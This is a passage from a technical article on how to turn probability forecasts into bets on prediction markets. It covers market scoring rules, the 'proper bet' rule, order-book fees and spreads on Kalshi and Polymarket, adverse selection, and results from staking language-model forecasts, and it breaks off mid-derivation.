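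With two outcomes, a limited budget only shortens the price move, but with three or more it can also change the move's direction. Suppose three outcomes each have a price of 1/3, and a trader with $20 believes their probabilities are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The best trade at b = 100 moves the prices to about 0.454, 0.273 and 0.273. The last two prices end up equal even though the trader thinks the second outcome is three times as likely as the third. A trader who reversed those two probabilities would make the same trade, so nobody could recover the forecast from it.

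*Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* (Fortnow and Sami, 2012) proves that, under mild smoothness conditions, no scoring rule for three or more outcomes always leads budget-limited traders to move prices straight toward their beliefs. As a solution, the paper proposes a modified market in which traders report their budgets along with their forecasts, and the market scales their trades accordingly.

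The third trader in the table has enough money but dislikes risk. This trader's utility is −e^(−aw), where w is wealth and a measures risk aversion. An a of 0.01 per dollar describes someone who would pay about $12 to avoid a coin toss that wins or loses $50. *Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets* (Abernethy, Kutty and colleagues, 2014) shows that such a trader stops trading when the price reaches a weighted average of the trader's belief and the starting price. With two outcomes, the average is taken in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and the belief's weight is 1/(1 + ab). In the example, the weight is one half. The forecast's log-odds are 0.847 and the starting price's are zero, so the trader stops at log-odds of 0.424, or a price of 0.604.

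The formula makes sense because the LMSR sets prices as a risk-averse trader would. Chen and Pennock (2012) show that its prices are those of a market maker that has the same kind of utility as the trader, with risk aversion 1/b, and adjusts prices to keep its expected utility constant. At b = 100, the trader and market maker are equally risk-averse, so the trade moves the price halfway to the trader's forecast in log-odds.

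This trader would not move the price any closer to 0.70 by returning to the market later. Abernethy and colleagues prove that a trader who already holds contracts behaves like someone with a more moderate belief and no contracts. After buying 42.4 contracts, the trader acts as if the forecast were 0.604. The price is now also 0.604, so the trader buys nothing more.

Even a trader with unlimited money and no fear of risk may not want to enter an honest forecast immediately. Chen and Pennock point out in their 2010 survey that immediate honesty is best only for someone who trades once. A trader who can return might first push the price the wrong way, wait for others to follow, and then profit by correcting it.

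### Proper bets on an order book

The largest prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, use order books instead of such a market maker. In an order book, traders fill standing offers from other traders. Gu and colleagues give several reasons for this choice: a market maker needs a subsidy for every market, its formula cannot respond to news, and American derivatives rules assume an order book. Polymarket started with an automated market maker and later switched.

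An order book removes the link between the forecast and the size of the trade. In an LMSR, a trader maximizes expected profit by buying until the price reaches 0.70. In an order book, the price may barely move after 84.7 contracts, or it may jump past 0.70 after ten. Gu and colleagues therefore use the position the market maker would have produced, which they call a proper bet, as a betting rule in any market.

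Every proper scoring rule comes from a convex function G, where G(p) is the score that a forecaster who believes p expects from reporting p. With two outcomes, the score of a report p is the height of the tangent to G at p, read off at 1 if the event happens and at 0 if it does not. If o is the outcome, the score is

S(p, o) = G(p) + G′(p)(o − p)

The proper bet for a forecast p at a price q is a position of G′(p) − G′(q) contracts, where G depends on the scoring rule. For the Brier score, G(p) = −p(1 − p), so the position is 2(p − q). For the logarithmic score, G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), so the position is the log-odds of p minus the log-odds of q. With a forecast of 0.70 and a price of 0.50, the Brier position is 0.40 contracts and the logarithmic position is 0.847. A bettor can multiply these by any scale, and a scale of 100 gives 40 and 84.7 contracts.

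With more than two outcomes, p is a list of probabilities and q a list of prices. The proper bet is ∇G(p) − ∇G(q), where ∇G lists the slope of G in each outcome's probability. The Brier bet on outcome k is 2(pₖ − qₖ) contracts. This version of the Brier score adds the squared errors over all outcomes, so with two outcomes its scores and positions are twice as large as those above.

Gu and colleagues prove their main result by comparing the profit from this position with the score gap. The proof needs one more quantity, the Bregman divergence:

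D_G(q, p) = G(q) − G(p) − G′(p)(q − p)

This is the expected amount by which the price would outscore the forecast if the price were exactly right. It is zero when forecast and price agree and positive otherwise. Adding it to the score gap S(p, o) − S(q, o) cancels every term that contains G itself, and leaves

score gap + D_G(q, p) = [G′(p) − G′(q)](o − q)

The right-hand side is the number of contracts multiplied by the profit on each one, so it is the profit from buying the whole position at price q. Real orders also incur slippage, the extra cost that arises because the order itself moves the price. Averaging over the true probabilities and subtracting slippage gives

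expected profit = expected score gap + D_G(q, p) − slippage

If slippage is no larger than the divergence, the proper bet makes money on average whenever the forecast outscores the price. The bettor can choose the position without knowing the true probability.

The running example shows how the terms fit together. The amounts below use the logarithmic score and a scale of 100.

| | Cut comes | No cut | Expected if 0.70 is right |
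|---|---|---|---|
| Score gap | +$33.65 | −$51.08 | +$8.23 |
| Divergence | +$8.72 | +$8.72 | +$8.72 |
| **Profit if every contract costs $0.50** | +$42.36 | −$42.36 | +$16.95 |
| Slippage in an LMSR with b = 100 | −$8.72 | −$8.72 | −$8.72 |
| **Profit in the LMSR** | +$33.65 | −$51.08 | +$8.23 |

In the LMSR, slippage and divergence cancel exactly, and the trader earns only the score gap. Gu and colleagues prove this for every market maker of this type. Their statement of the result correctly uses D_G(q, p), but the last line of their proof has D_G(p, q), which would be $8.23 and would not cancel the slippage.

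In an order book, slippage can be smaller or larger than the divergence. Suppose the book offers 20 contracts at $0.50 and the rest at $0.65. The 84.7 contracts then cost $52.07, including $9.71 of slippage. If the true probability is 0.605, the forecast has a slightly better expected score than the price, but the bet loses $0.81 on average.

A smaller bet can often solve this problem. Where the price rises gradually, slippage grows roughly with the square of the order's size, while the score gap and the divergence grow in proportion to it. Buying a tenth as many contracts from the LMSR cuts slippage from $8.72 to about $0.09, but the divergence only to $0.87.

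### Three forecasts and their profits

Gu and colleagues use three examples to show that a forecast can be more accurate than the market price and still lose money, even when trading costs nothing. In the first, a forecaster gives three outcomes probabilities of 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04. The prices are $0.80, $0.10 and $0.10, and the true probabilities are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80. The forecast and the prices are both badly wrong, but the forecast has a slightly better expected Brier score. A Kelly bettor with $1 buys 0.8, 3.2 and 0.4 contracts on the three outcomes. These pay $0.72 on average, so the bettor loses an average of 28% of the bankroll.

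The second forecaster gives probabilities of 0.61, 0.39 and zero, when the prices are $0.10, $0.89 and $0.01 and the true probabilities are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.85. The largest gap between forecast and price is on the first outcome, but a bettor who buys only that contract pays $0.10 for something worth $0.05. The forecast's advantage is on the second outcome, which is heavily overpriced, and the proper bet's profit comes from selling that contract.

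In the third example the forecaster is less accurate than the market. The forecast is 0.90, the price is $0.50 and the true probability is 0.60. Buying one contract still earns $0.10 on average because the forecast and the true probability are both above the price.

| Example | Brier score gap | Divergence | Expected profit of the proper bet | Expected profit of the other bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
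| Kelly | +0.062 | 0.078 | +$0.140 | −$0.28 per $1 of bankroll |
| Largest gap | +0.212 | 0.510 | +$0.722 | −$0.05 per contract |
| Inaccurate forecaster | −0.160 | 0.320 | +$0.160 | +$0.10 per contract |

The third row shows why profit on a bet doesn't prove that the forecast was more accurate than the price. The forecaster has a worse score, but the divergence is larger than the difference in scores, so the bet still makes money. With two outcomes and no trading costs, the bettor makes money on average if the true probability is anywhere on the forecast's side of the price. The forecast has the better expected Brier score only if it is also closer to the true probability than the price is. With a forecast of 0.90 and a price of $0.50, the bet is profitable on average at any true probability above 0.50, but the forecast has the better expected score only above 0.70.

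The first example is weaker evidence against Kelly betting than it may seem. Gu and colleagues attribute the loss to the Kelly bettor's assumption that the forecast is the true probability, but the scoring rule also matters. The forecast is better than the price by the Brier score but much worse by the logarithmic score, where the expected gap is −0.639. The logarithmic proper bet also loses money in this example.

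If a forecast has a better expected logarithmic score than the market price and trading is free, a Kelly bettor who uses the forecast increases their log wealth on average. Their expected wealth also rises, because the logarithm is concave. Kelly betting doesn't guarantee an expected profit for a bettor who has beaten the market only on Brier scores, so that bettor should use the Brier bet.

### In what sense the proper bet is unique

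Gu and colleagues also prove that the proper bet is "essentially" the only rule that makes money whenever the forecast outscores the price under a given scoring rule. A rule still counts as "essentially the same" if it multiplies the position by any positive number or adds an equal number of contracts on every outcome. Adding these contracts doesn't change the profit, because a complete set costs $1 and always pays $1. The position can also differ from the proper bet when the forecast is well away from the price.

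As the forecast approaches the price, the theorem fixes only the position's direction, meaning the proportions in which the bettor buys and sells the outcomes. The proof compares the proper bet with a rival rule's position after removing complete sets from both and scaling them to the same length. If they still point in different directions, some shift in the true probabilities away from the price benefits the proper bet and hurts the rival. When the forecast is close enough to the price, the forecast outscores the price under those probabilities, so the rival loses money in a case where it was supposed to make money.

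By this definition, Kelly betting is essentially the same as the logarithmic proper bet. For each dollar of bankroll, a Kelly bettor holds pₖ/qₖ contracts on outcome k. Removing one complete set leaves pₖ/qₖ − 1, which is approximately ln(pₖ/qₖ) when forecast and price are close.

With two outcomes, the theorem puts almost no constraint on the size of the stake. After removing complete sets, a bettor can only buy the contract, sell it or do nothing. The proper bet is to buy when the forecast is above the price and to sell when it is below. One contract, a Kelly stake and the whole bankroll all meet the condition, as long as they are on the correct side.

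Stake size matters when a bettor's accuracy is averaged over many questions. Suppose three contracts each cost $0.50. The model assigns the first event a probability of 0.90, and it happens. It assigns the other two 0.55 each, and neither happens. The model's total Brier score is better than the market's by 0.135, but buying one contract on each question would have lost $0.50. A bettor using the Brier proper bet buys 0.8 contracts on the first question and 0.1 on each of the others, and makes $0.30. This profit equals the total score gap of 0.135 plus the total divergence of 0.165.

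The decomposition holds for every realized outcome, so it also holds for totals. If a bettor uses proper bets on a fixed scale and total slippage is no larger than total divergence, beating the market's average score guarantees a profit. If trading is free, a Kelly bettor whose bets settle one after another has a similar guarantee for the logarithmic score, because the score gaps add up to the change in log wealth.

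### Spreads and changing prices

Real markets have different prices for buying and selling, and the difference is called the spread. Suppose a contract that pays if the cut comes costs $0.53 and one that pays if it does not costs $0.51. Together they cost $1.04, although exactly one of them will pay $1. In the version of the proper bet that accounts for the spread, the bettor buys the first contract if the forecast is above 0.53, buys the second if it is below 0.49, and does nothing in between.

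The bet-size formula now uses the price the bettor would actually pay. For a forecast of 0.70 and a price of $0.53, the Brier bet is 2(0.70 − 0.53) = 0.34 contracts, down from 0.40 at a price of $0.50. The forecast also has to outscore this less favorable price. If the true probability were 0.526, a forecast of 0.54 would outscore the midpoint price of $0.51, but a bettor who paid $0.53 for the contract would lose money on average.

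The same method works for overlapping outcomes, such as one contract on whether the price of bitcoin will pass $70,000 and another on whether it will pass $80,000. The bettor treats each contract as a separate two-outcome market.

Prices also change before settlement, and Gu and colleagues describe two ways to respond. A bettor can make a new proper bet at every step and hold all the contracts until the end, or keep the total position equal to the current proper bet, selling contracts as the price approaches the forecast. For example, under the Brier bet with a scale of 100, a bettor with a forecast of 0.70 buys 40 contracts at $0.50. If the price then rises to $0.60, the bettor buys 20 more under the first method but sells 20 under the second.

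The first approach is profitable on average if the forecasts outscore the prices on the final outcome. The second only requires the forecast to predict the next price better than the current price does. Gu and colleagues tested proper bets on archived AI forecasts, then used the second approach in a small live test.

### Choosing the scale

The guarantee covers only expected profit, not growth or risk. Without slippage, it gives no reason to stop before staking everything. Gu and colleagues leave risk-adjusted versions to future work.

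Suppose a bettor with $100 makes the logarithmic bet at a scale of 100 every time, with a forecast of 0.70 and a price of $0.50. Each bet risks $42.36, so after two losses the bettor has $15.27 left and cannot afford a third bet. Even if the forecast is exactly right, there is a 9% chance that the first two bets both lose. A Kelly bettor avoids this by staking less as the bankroll shrinks.

The scoring rule also determines how bet size varies with the price. This table shows the number of contracts for proper bets at a scale of 100 and for a Kelly bettor with $100, assuming the price doesn't move.

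| Forecast | Price | Brier bet | Logarithmic bet | Kelly bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | $0.50 | 20 | 40.5 | 40 |
| 0.70 | $0.50 | 40 | 84.7 | 80 |
| 0.99 | $0.50 | 98 | 459.5 | 196 |
| 0.11 | $0.01 | 20 | 250 | 1,010 |

The Brier bet depends only on the edge, so it is the same size in the first and last rows. The other two bets are for many more contracts when the price is very low, because raising a probability from 0.01 to 0.11 changes the log-odds much more than raising it from 0.50 to 0.60.

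A bettor can approximate Kelly betting by setting the scale of the logarithmic bet equal to the bankroll and updating it after every settlement. This works well when the forecast is near the price, as in the first row. But with a forecast of 0.99 and a price of $0.50, the logarithmic bet would cost about $230, more than twice the bankroll.

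## Liquidity, fees and capital tied up until settlement

Kelly stakes and proper bets are both calculated from a single price, but an order book rarely has enough contracts at one price to fill a large order. The bettor also pays a fee on most trades and has to wait until settlement for the payout.

### From forecast to filled order

Here is an invented order book for the rate-cut contract:

| Standing offer | Price | Contracts |
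|---|---|---|
| Sell | $0.56 | 40 |
| Sell | $0.53 | 30 |
| Sell | $0.51 | 30 |
| Buy | $0.49 | 30 |
| Buy | $0.47 | 40 |

The spread is two cents around the running example's midpoint of $0.50. At $0.50, a Kelly bettor with $100 and a forecast of 0.70 wants 80 contracts. Only 30 are available at $0.51, so the bettor buys those, then 30 at $0.53 and 20 at $0.56. The bettor pays $42.40 in total, an average of $0.53 per contract. This is three cents above the midpoint, of which one cent is half the spread and two are slippage.

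The trader also pays a fee. Exchanges distinguish takers, who fill a standing offer, from makers, whose orders wait in the book. In a fee schedule filed with the US derivatives regulator in 2022, Kalshi set the taker fee at 0.07 × C × P × (1 − P), where C is the number of contracts and P is the price. The betting news site InGame listed the same formula in September 2026, with half the rate for stock-index markets. The fee on this order is $1.39, or 1.7 cents per contract.

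Polymarket uses the same formula with a rate that depends on the subject. In late November 2026 the rate was 0.05 for elections, sports and finance, 0.01 for economics and weather, and zero for geopolitics. The order would cost $0.20 in fees at the economics rate and $0.99 at the elections rate. Polymarket's exchange for US customers had a flat rate of 0.05 in September, according to InGame.

| Price used | Cost per contract | Edge left | Expected profit on 80 contracts |
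|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | $0.500 | 0.200 | $16.00 |
| Best offer | $0.510 | 0.190 | $15.20 |
| Average price paid | $0.530 | 0.170 | $13.60 |
| With Polymarket's economics fee | $0.532 | 0.168 | $13.40 |
| With Kalshi's fee | $0.547 | 0.153 | $12.21 |

Costs on Kalshi take about a quarter of the edge. They don't depend on the bettor's forecast, so they take a larger share of a smaller edge. With a forecast of 0.60, they reduce the expected profit from $8.00 to $4.21. A forecast of 0.54 is still above the midpoint, but the order loses $0.59 on average.

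The bettor should also want fewer than the 80 contracts in the Kelly stake, which assumed that every contract costs $0.50. At the actual prices in the order book, the bettor maximizes expected log wealth by buying the first 60 contracts and none of those at $0.56, with or without the fee. The trading agent in *Beyond Forecasting* handles this more crudely, by skipping markets with too little liquidity and capping each stake at what is available. A patient bettor could instead buy 30 contracts and wait for new sellers, at the risk that the price moves first.

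Kalshi's fee per contract is largest at a price of $0.50, but as a share of the money staked it is 0.07 × (1 − P), where P is the price. The share is 3.5% at $0.50, about 6.7% at $0.05 and 0.35% at $0.95, so people who buy long shots pay the most for each dollar at risk. Robinhood's flat fee of two cents per contract is worse for them, since InGame points out that it is 40% of the cost of a five-cent contract. Rounding also makes very small orders more expensive. Under the rules in Kalshi's *Fee Rounding*, an ordinary customer's balance moves in whole cents, so a single contract at $0.01 costs $0.02.

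### The band in which no trade pays

Let a be the lowest price at which someone will sell, b the highest price at which someone will buy, and k the fee rate. Buying one contract makes money on average only if the forecast exceeds the price plus the fee:

p > a + k·a(1 − a)

Selling at b brings in b minus the fee, so it makes money on average only if

p < b − k·b(1 − b)

Between these limits neither trade pays. In the invented book, with Kalshi's rate, the limits are 0.5275 and 0.4725.

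| Spread around $0.50 | Fee rate | Sell below | Buy above | Width of band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | 0.01 (Polymarket, economics) | 0.488 | 0.512 | 2.5 points |
| 2 cents | 0.05 (Polymarket, elections) | 0.478 | 0.522 | 4.5 points |
| 2 cents | 0.07 (Kalshi) | 0.473 | 0.527 | 5.5 points |
| 10 cents | 0.07 (Kalshi) | 0.433 | 0.567 | 13.5 points |

According to InGame, spreads are typically one or two cents in busy markets and five to ten cents or more in thin ones. In a thin market, the spread therefore matters far more than the fee, and a forecaster who disagrees with the midpoint by six points may have no trade worth making.

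The width of the band is also the cost of buying a contract and immediately selling it. In the third row, someone who plans to sell before settlement therefore needs the price to rise by at least 5.5 cents to break even, while someone who holds until settlement pays the fee only once.

Forecasters inside the band rarely show up in the order book. Hassoun (2026), in *Probabilistic Beliefs in Forecasting and Prediction Markets*, studied thin order books on Polymarket, including one for a basketball game between the Knicks and the Celtics. The visible orders clustered away from the midpoint, leaving a gap around it. Hassoun models this gap as the result of a filter that hides moderate beliefs, and tries to reconstruct those beliefs from the visible orders. Taking the visible orders as the full range of opinion would overstate how much traders disagree.

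### Waiting orders and adverse selection

A bettor can avoid paying the spread by becoming a maker. Instead of buying at $0.51, the bettor offers to buy at $0.50 and waits. Polymarket charges makers nothing and pays them rebates out of the takers' fees. Kalshi charges makers in some markets and, according to Kalshi's *Fees*, only when the order fills. InGame reports that Kalshi's maker fee is a quarter of its taker fee, or 0.4 cents at a price of $0.50.

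The apparent saving is 2.3 cents per contract, but the bettor is exposed to adverse selection. Someone else decides when the order fills, and that person is most eager to sell when they have reason to think the contract is worth less than $0.50.

Suppose the forecast of 0.70 is correct given what the bettor knows. Some potential sellers want their money back, while others have already heard what the central bank will do. Say the order fills half the time when a cut is coming, because only the first group sells, and 80% of the time when it is not. Out of 1,000 orders, 350 fill when a cut is coming and 240 when it is not. The cut therefore comes in only 59% of the cases in which the order fills, and the bettor's edge at $0.50 is 9 cents per contract rather than 20. With an equally correct forecast of 0.55, the cut would come in 43% of those cases, and the bettor would lose nearly 7 cents per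 contract.

Forecasts can be well calibrated over all questions and still be too high on the orders that fill. Detecting this requires a record of which orders other people accepted, as well as the forecasts and outcomes.

*Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) analyzes 41.6 million Kalshi trades, using methods from stock-market research that estimate how much of a price move reflects a trader's information. Informed trades moved prices more in single-name markets, where a few people may know the answer, than in broad-based ones. Makers still earned twice as much per contract in single-name markets, with only modestly wider spreads, although trading against better-informed people should have caused them losses or led them to quote much wider spreads. Bartlett's explanation is that other traders buy too many "yes" contracts in markets that mostly settle "no", and their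 losses more than cover what makers lose to informed traders. Makers who sell "yes" contracts in such markets profit from those losses, while someone who bets on a model that often favors "yes" is among the traders losing money.

*Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) finds that markets with wider spreads had lower forecast errors, and attributes the correlation to niche markets where specialists trade and casual bettors stay away. If that explanation is right, an outsider with a model would pay more to trade in these markets, and their prices would be more accurate and so harder to beat.

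Exchanges sometimes set fees to limit adverse selection. Early in 2026, fast traders were profiting in Polymarket's 15-minute cryptocurrency markets by trading on price changes before makers updated their offers. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket Introduces Dynamic Fees to Curb Latency Arbitrage in Short-Term Crypto Markets* describes a new taker fee of up to about 3.15% on a 50-cent contract, more than the typical margin on these trades. The fee put these traders inside the no-trade band, and Polymarket paid the proceeds to makers.

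### Execution and information as sources of profit

If costs and timing matter this much, good forecasters may not be the traders who make money. Joshua Della Vedova tested this in *Who Profits from Prediction Markets? Execution, not Information* (2026). Every contract ends at $1 or nothing, so he could calculate each trade's final profit or loss. According to LeCompte's *Prediction Versus Execution*, the study splits a trader's return into a directional component, which reflects whether the trader picked the winning outcome, and an execution component, which reflects the entry price relative to the final value. The study also sorts traders by activity, and labels as bots the 73,935 accounts that made more than 50 trades a day or more than 1,000 in total.

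According to *Who Actually Profits from Prediction Markets?*, FatherSon's summary on a site for programmers, ordinary traders in a dataset of 222 million trades picked winners more than half the time but still lost money overall. Automated traders made nine-figure profits with close to coin-flip accuracy. Another summary, Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, reports that skill at picking winners was almost unrelated to skill at making money. Accurate traders tended to buy after the price reflected the news. The bots behaved more like market makers, earning from early positions and from orders left waiting to be filled.

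This is strong evidence that picking winners does not make money, but weaker evidence that forecasting doesn't. Anyone who buys favorites can easily pick the winner more than half the time. If contracts at $0.90 pay out 85% of the time, their buyer is usually right but loses an average of five cents per contract. A score gap would show this because, unlike a count of winners, it compares the forecast with the price. The split also counts the benefit of a low entry price as execution. If a trader learns something first and buys before the price moves, the profit comes from information, but much of it would appear as execution.

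Kalshi's election markets show a similar divide between heavy and occasional traders. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) groups users by how many trades they made and reports each group's profit per dollar traded, after fees.

| Trades made | Share of users | Share of dollar volume | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% |
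| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% |

Fees can't explain the first row, since Kalshi's standard fee is never more than 7% of the stake, apart from rounding. The paper suggests that a single trade is often an expression of support, like a vote. It also concludes that the heaviest traders held the most accurate positions on average, which gives information a larger role than Della Vedova does. These returns can't settle the disagreement because they depend on both the quality of the forecast and the quality of the price paid. The best-performing group makes only 1.5 cents per dollar traded, so an extra cent of slippage on a 50-cent contract would turn its profit into a loss.

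### A week or a year

To compare bets that settle at different times, *Beyond Forecasting* ranks them by a time-normalized return:

(p/q − 1) × 30/T

Here T is the number of days to settlement, with a minimum of one. The first factor is the expected profit per dollar staked, and the second converts it to a monthly rate.

The table compares two hypothetical contracts that each cost $0.50. One settles in a week and has a forecast of 0.55, and the other settles in a year and has a forecast of 0.70. The table also compares them at $0.5275, the cost of the first contracts in the invented order book including Kalshi's fee.

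| | Settles in a week, forecast 0.55 | Settles in a year, forecast 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return at $0.50 | 10% | 40% |
| Time-normalized return at $0.50 | 43% a month | 3.3% a month |
| Expected return at $0.5275 | 4.3% | 33% |
| Time-normalized return at $0.5275 | 18% a month | 2.7% a month |

The weekly contract scores much higher on this measure, even though its edge is a quarter as large. It is also more sensitive to costs, which take more than half of its return but less than a fifth of the other contract's. A bettor who moves from one short contract to the next pays the spread and the fee every time.

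The ranking assumes that another bet just as good will be available next week. The paper uses the score only to rank bets, not as a rate at which money would compound. With a fixed stake, a bettor would need eight weekly bets like this one to match the expected profit on the year-long contract. If the bettor finds only three a year, the year-long contract is the better use of the same money.

The score also leaves out how much a bettor can sensibly stake. At $0.5275, full Kelly puts 4.8% of the bankroll on the weekly contract and 36.5% on the year-long one. If both forecasts are right and a new weekly contract always follows the last, a year of weekly bets adds 0.053 to log wealth and the single long bet adds 0.062. The weekly contract therefore produces slightly less growth, even though it scores nearly seven times higher. A bettor with enough cash could hold both, so the score is most useful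 when there isn't enough cash to fund every good bet.

### Why long-dated prices can stay wrong

Money tied up in a long-dated contract also can't earn returns outside the market. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, gives the example of a trader who can pay $0.50 for a contract worth $0.60. The expected gain is ten cents whether the contract settles tomorrow or in five years. Over five years, the same $0.50 in a bond that yields 4% would gain almost eleven cents with much less risk.

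Tying up capital until settlement creates another no-trade band, even without spreads or fees. Let R be what a dollar invested elsewhere would grow to by settlement, which is about 1.10 if other investments return 5% a year and settlement is two years away. A buyer pays the price q and needs the forecast probability p to exceed qR. A seller puts up 1 − q and needs 1 − p to exceed (1 − q)R.

| Price | Selling pays if the forecast is below | Buying pays if the forecast is above |
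|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | 0.118 | 0.221 |
| $0.50 | 0.449 | 0.551 |
| $0.90 | 0.890 | 0.992 |

At high and low prices the band is lopsided, so the price can stay closer to $0.50 than traders' beliefs are. If everyone believes an event has a 95% chance, nobody gains by buying at $0.90, so the price can remain five points too low even though every trader knows it. Likewise, if everyone believes the chance is 15%, nobody gains by selling at $0.20, so the price can remain five points too high.

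Maresca traces this asymmetry to a 2012 analysis by Antweiler, and cites a 2013 study by Page and Clemen that found the same pattern in 1,787 markets on the exchange Intrade. Prices were well calibrated near settlement, but long before it, likely events were priced too low and unlikely ones too high. Such data can't isolate the effect of tied-up capital, because people also know less about an event when it is far in the future.

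### Paying interest on open positions

An exchange can narrow this band by paying interest on money in open positions. Kalshi began doing so in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025. InGame gives Kalshi's rate as 3.25% a year in one place and about 4% in another. At 3.25%, if the price stays at $0.90 for two years, a buyer who could earn 5% a year elsewhere needs a forecast above 0.933 instead of 0.992, so someone with a forecast of 0.95 would now buy.

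The interest gives traders less reason to tie up money than the same rate at a bank would. The exchange calculates it on the position's current value, so a trader who buys 1,000 contracts at $0.50 earns interest on only $250 if the price falls to $0.25. The trader also loses the original $500 if the bet loses.

Maresca tested the policy in simulated markets where language models traded contracts that settled in either four days or two years, with and without interest. The models had the same information at both horizons, and Maresca knew the true probabilities, which removes the main problem with the Intrade data.

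Without interest, the longer horizon made prices less accurate, widened spreads and reduced trading. But it added only 0.72 percentage points of price bias, compared with about 6 points in an extension of Antweiler's model and 4.7 to 10.9 points in Page and Clemen's data. Paying interest removed about 83% of the horizon's effect on accuracy. It also raised the share of wealth that agents put into the market from 16.9% to 61.6%, close to the 74.9% they committed when settlement was four days away.

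The result for participation follows from ordinary incentives, and people have no obvious reason to respond in the opposite direction. The small bias is harder to carry over to real markets. In earlier experiments that Maresca cites, language models priced assets closer to their fundamental value than human traders did, so prices in a market of people may drift further from the truth over two years. When Maresca wrote in February 2026, this could not yet be checked on either exchange, because no market with a horizon of more than a year and a half had both opened and settled since the interest payments began.

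## What happened when model forecasts were staked

Researchers have used model forecasts to bet on prediction markets, mostly in simulations that replay recorded prices and occasionally with real money. Simulated returns range from losing the whole bankroll to gaining more than 1,200%, and one live test gained 80% in 26 days. The staking rule accounts for much of that spread, so a return is hard to interpret without knowing the rule used.

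### Simulated bets at recorded prices

The Prophet Arena benchmark simulates a bet of one dollar on every market. It compares p divided by the price of "yes" with 1 − p divided by the price of "no", and buys the side with the higher ratio. This maximizes expected profit for someone who has to bet the dollar. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* applies the rule to 23 language models on 1,367 Kalshi events, three-quarters of them in sports, that settled before October 11, 2025. Every model saw the same news and the same prices. The paper highlights five of the models:

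| Forecaster | Brier penalty | Returned per $1 bet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | $0.943 |
| Market price | 0.187 | $0.899 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | $0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | $0.909 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | $0.883 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | $0.805 |

None of these models broke even. The market row is in effect the loss from buying "yes" everywhere, because a forecaster who repeats the price has no preferred side and the rule as written buys "yes" on ties. GPT-5 lost about four cents less per dollar than this baseline, but the 95% intervals for the two returns overlap. Claude Sonnet 4 scored worse than the market price but lost slightly less than the baseline.

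Staking the same amount on every market can hurt a forecaster with small edges. The rule stakes a dollar on a forecast of 0.06 at a price of $0.05, just as it does on a forecast of 0.70 at $0.50. In the first case, the dollar buys 20 contracts, and the bettor gains 20 cents on average if the true probability is 0.06 but loses 20 cents on average if it is 0.04. The rule also bets even when the forecast and price nearly agree.

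*PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026) tested seven language models on 5,097 Polymarket markets that later settled, using order books and related news recorded between February 6 and 12, 2026. A model could skip a market or trade by naming an outcome and a confidence between 0 and 1. The simulation discarded trades with confidence below 0.6, staked $10 times the confidence on the rest, and filled the orders from the recorded offers, so the results include slippage.

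| Model | Share of trades on the winning side | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | +6.2% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 62.1% | +17.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 59.1% | −12.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.0% | −17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 53.5% | −11.4% |
| Trinity Large | 42.7% | −9.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 42.6% | −25.2% |

The profits of MiMo-V2-Flash and Gemini 3 Flash are weak evidence of skill. Some winning long shots returned more than 1,000%, which makes the average return very noisy. The two models' average returns per trade were only 0.02 and 0.01 standard deviations above zero, respectively. Each model made about 5,100 predictions, and even if every one had led to an independent trade, both averages would be less than two standard errors above zero. The losses of Grok, GPT-OSS and MiniMax are much harder to attribute to chance, because their average returns were around 0.2 standard deviations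 below zero.

The staking rule also does not account for the price. At a confidence of 0.86, it stakes $8.60 whether the price is $0.50 or $0.95, even though buying makes sense only at the lower price. The confidence figures also contained little information. They averaged between 0.81 and 0.87 for every model, whether it picked the winner 43% or 75% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues chose not to calculate Brier scores, arguing that volatile markets provide no reliable reference probability. But a Brier score requires only a forecast and an outcome. Without these scores, readers cannot tell whether the five losing models' forecasts were less accurate than the market price or whether the models staked them badly.

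### Profits from forecasts that scored worse than the price

Gu and colleagues separate these two explanations. They collected 94,453 forecasts on Kalshi and Polymarket events from 18 models, counting the same model with a different prompt as a separate model. Their simulation uses recorded buying and selling prices but assumes orders never move them. When positions come from the Brier proper bet, each model's profit splits exactly into its score gap and its divergence, which grows with the distance between forecast and price.

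This table shows seven of the 18 models, with all amounts per $100 spent. The last column gives the return from an equal bet on every market, calculated from the differences the paper reports. B marks one version of the prompt.

| Model | Score gap | Divergence | Profit, Brier bet | Profit, equal bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +11.7 | 27.2 | +38.9 | +8.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | 16.7 | +29.0 | +2.2 |
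| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9 | 15.9 | +26.7 | +4.3 |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | −15.4 | 32.2 | +16.8 | +3.8 |
| Qwen 3.5+ (B) | −58.4 | 64.0 | +5.6 | −2.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | −65.0 | 64.8 | −0.2 | −2.5 |
| Grok 4.5 | −37.5 | 32.0 | −5.5 | −0.9 |

Ten of the 18 models made money with the Brier bet. Five of them scored better than the price, which guarantees a profit when there is no slippage. The other five made money despite scoring worse than the price. GPT-5.5 (B) is the only model whose 95% interval for profit from this bet excludes zero, and that interval is wide, from 2.3% to 33.3%.

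GPT-5.5's forecasts were useful but too far from the price. The figures in the table are enough to show this. Suppose a bettor had moved every forecast toward the price and kept only a share λ of the gap between them. The Brier position is proportional to the gap, so the profit would have been 16.8λ. The divergence is the square of the gap, so it would have been 32.2λ². The score gap is the difference between the two:

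16.8λ − 32.2λ²

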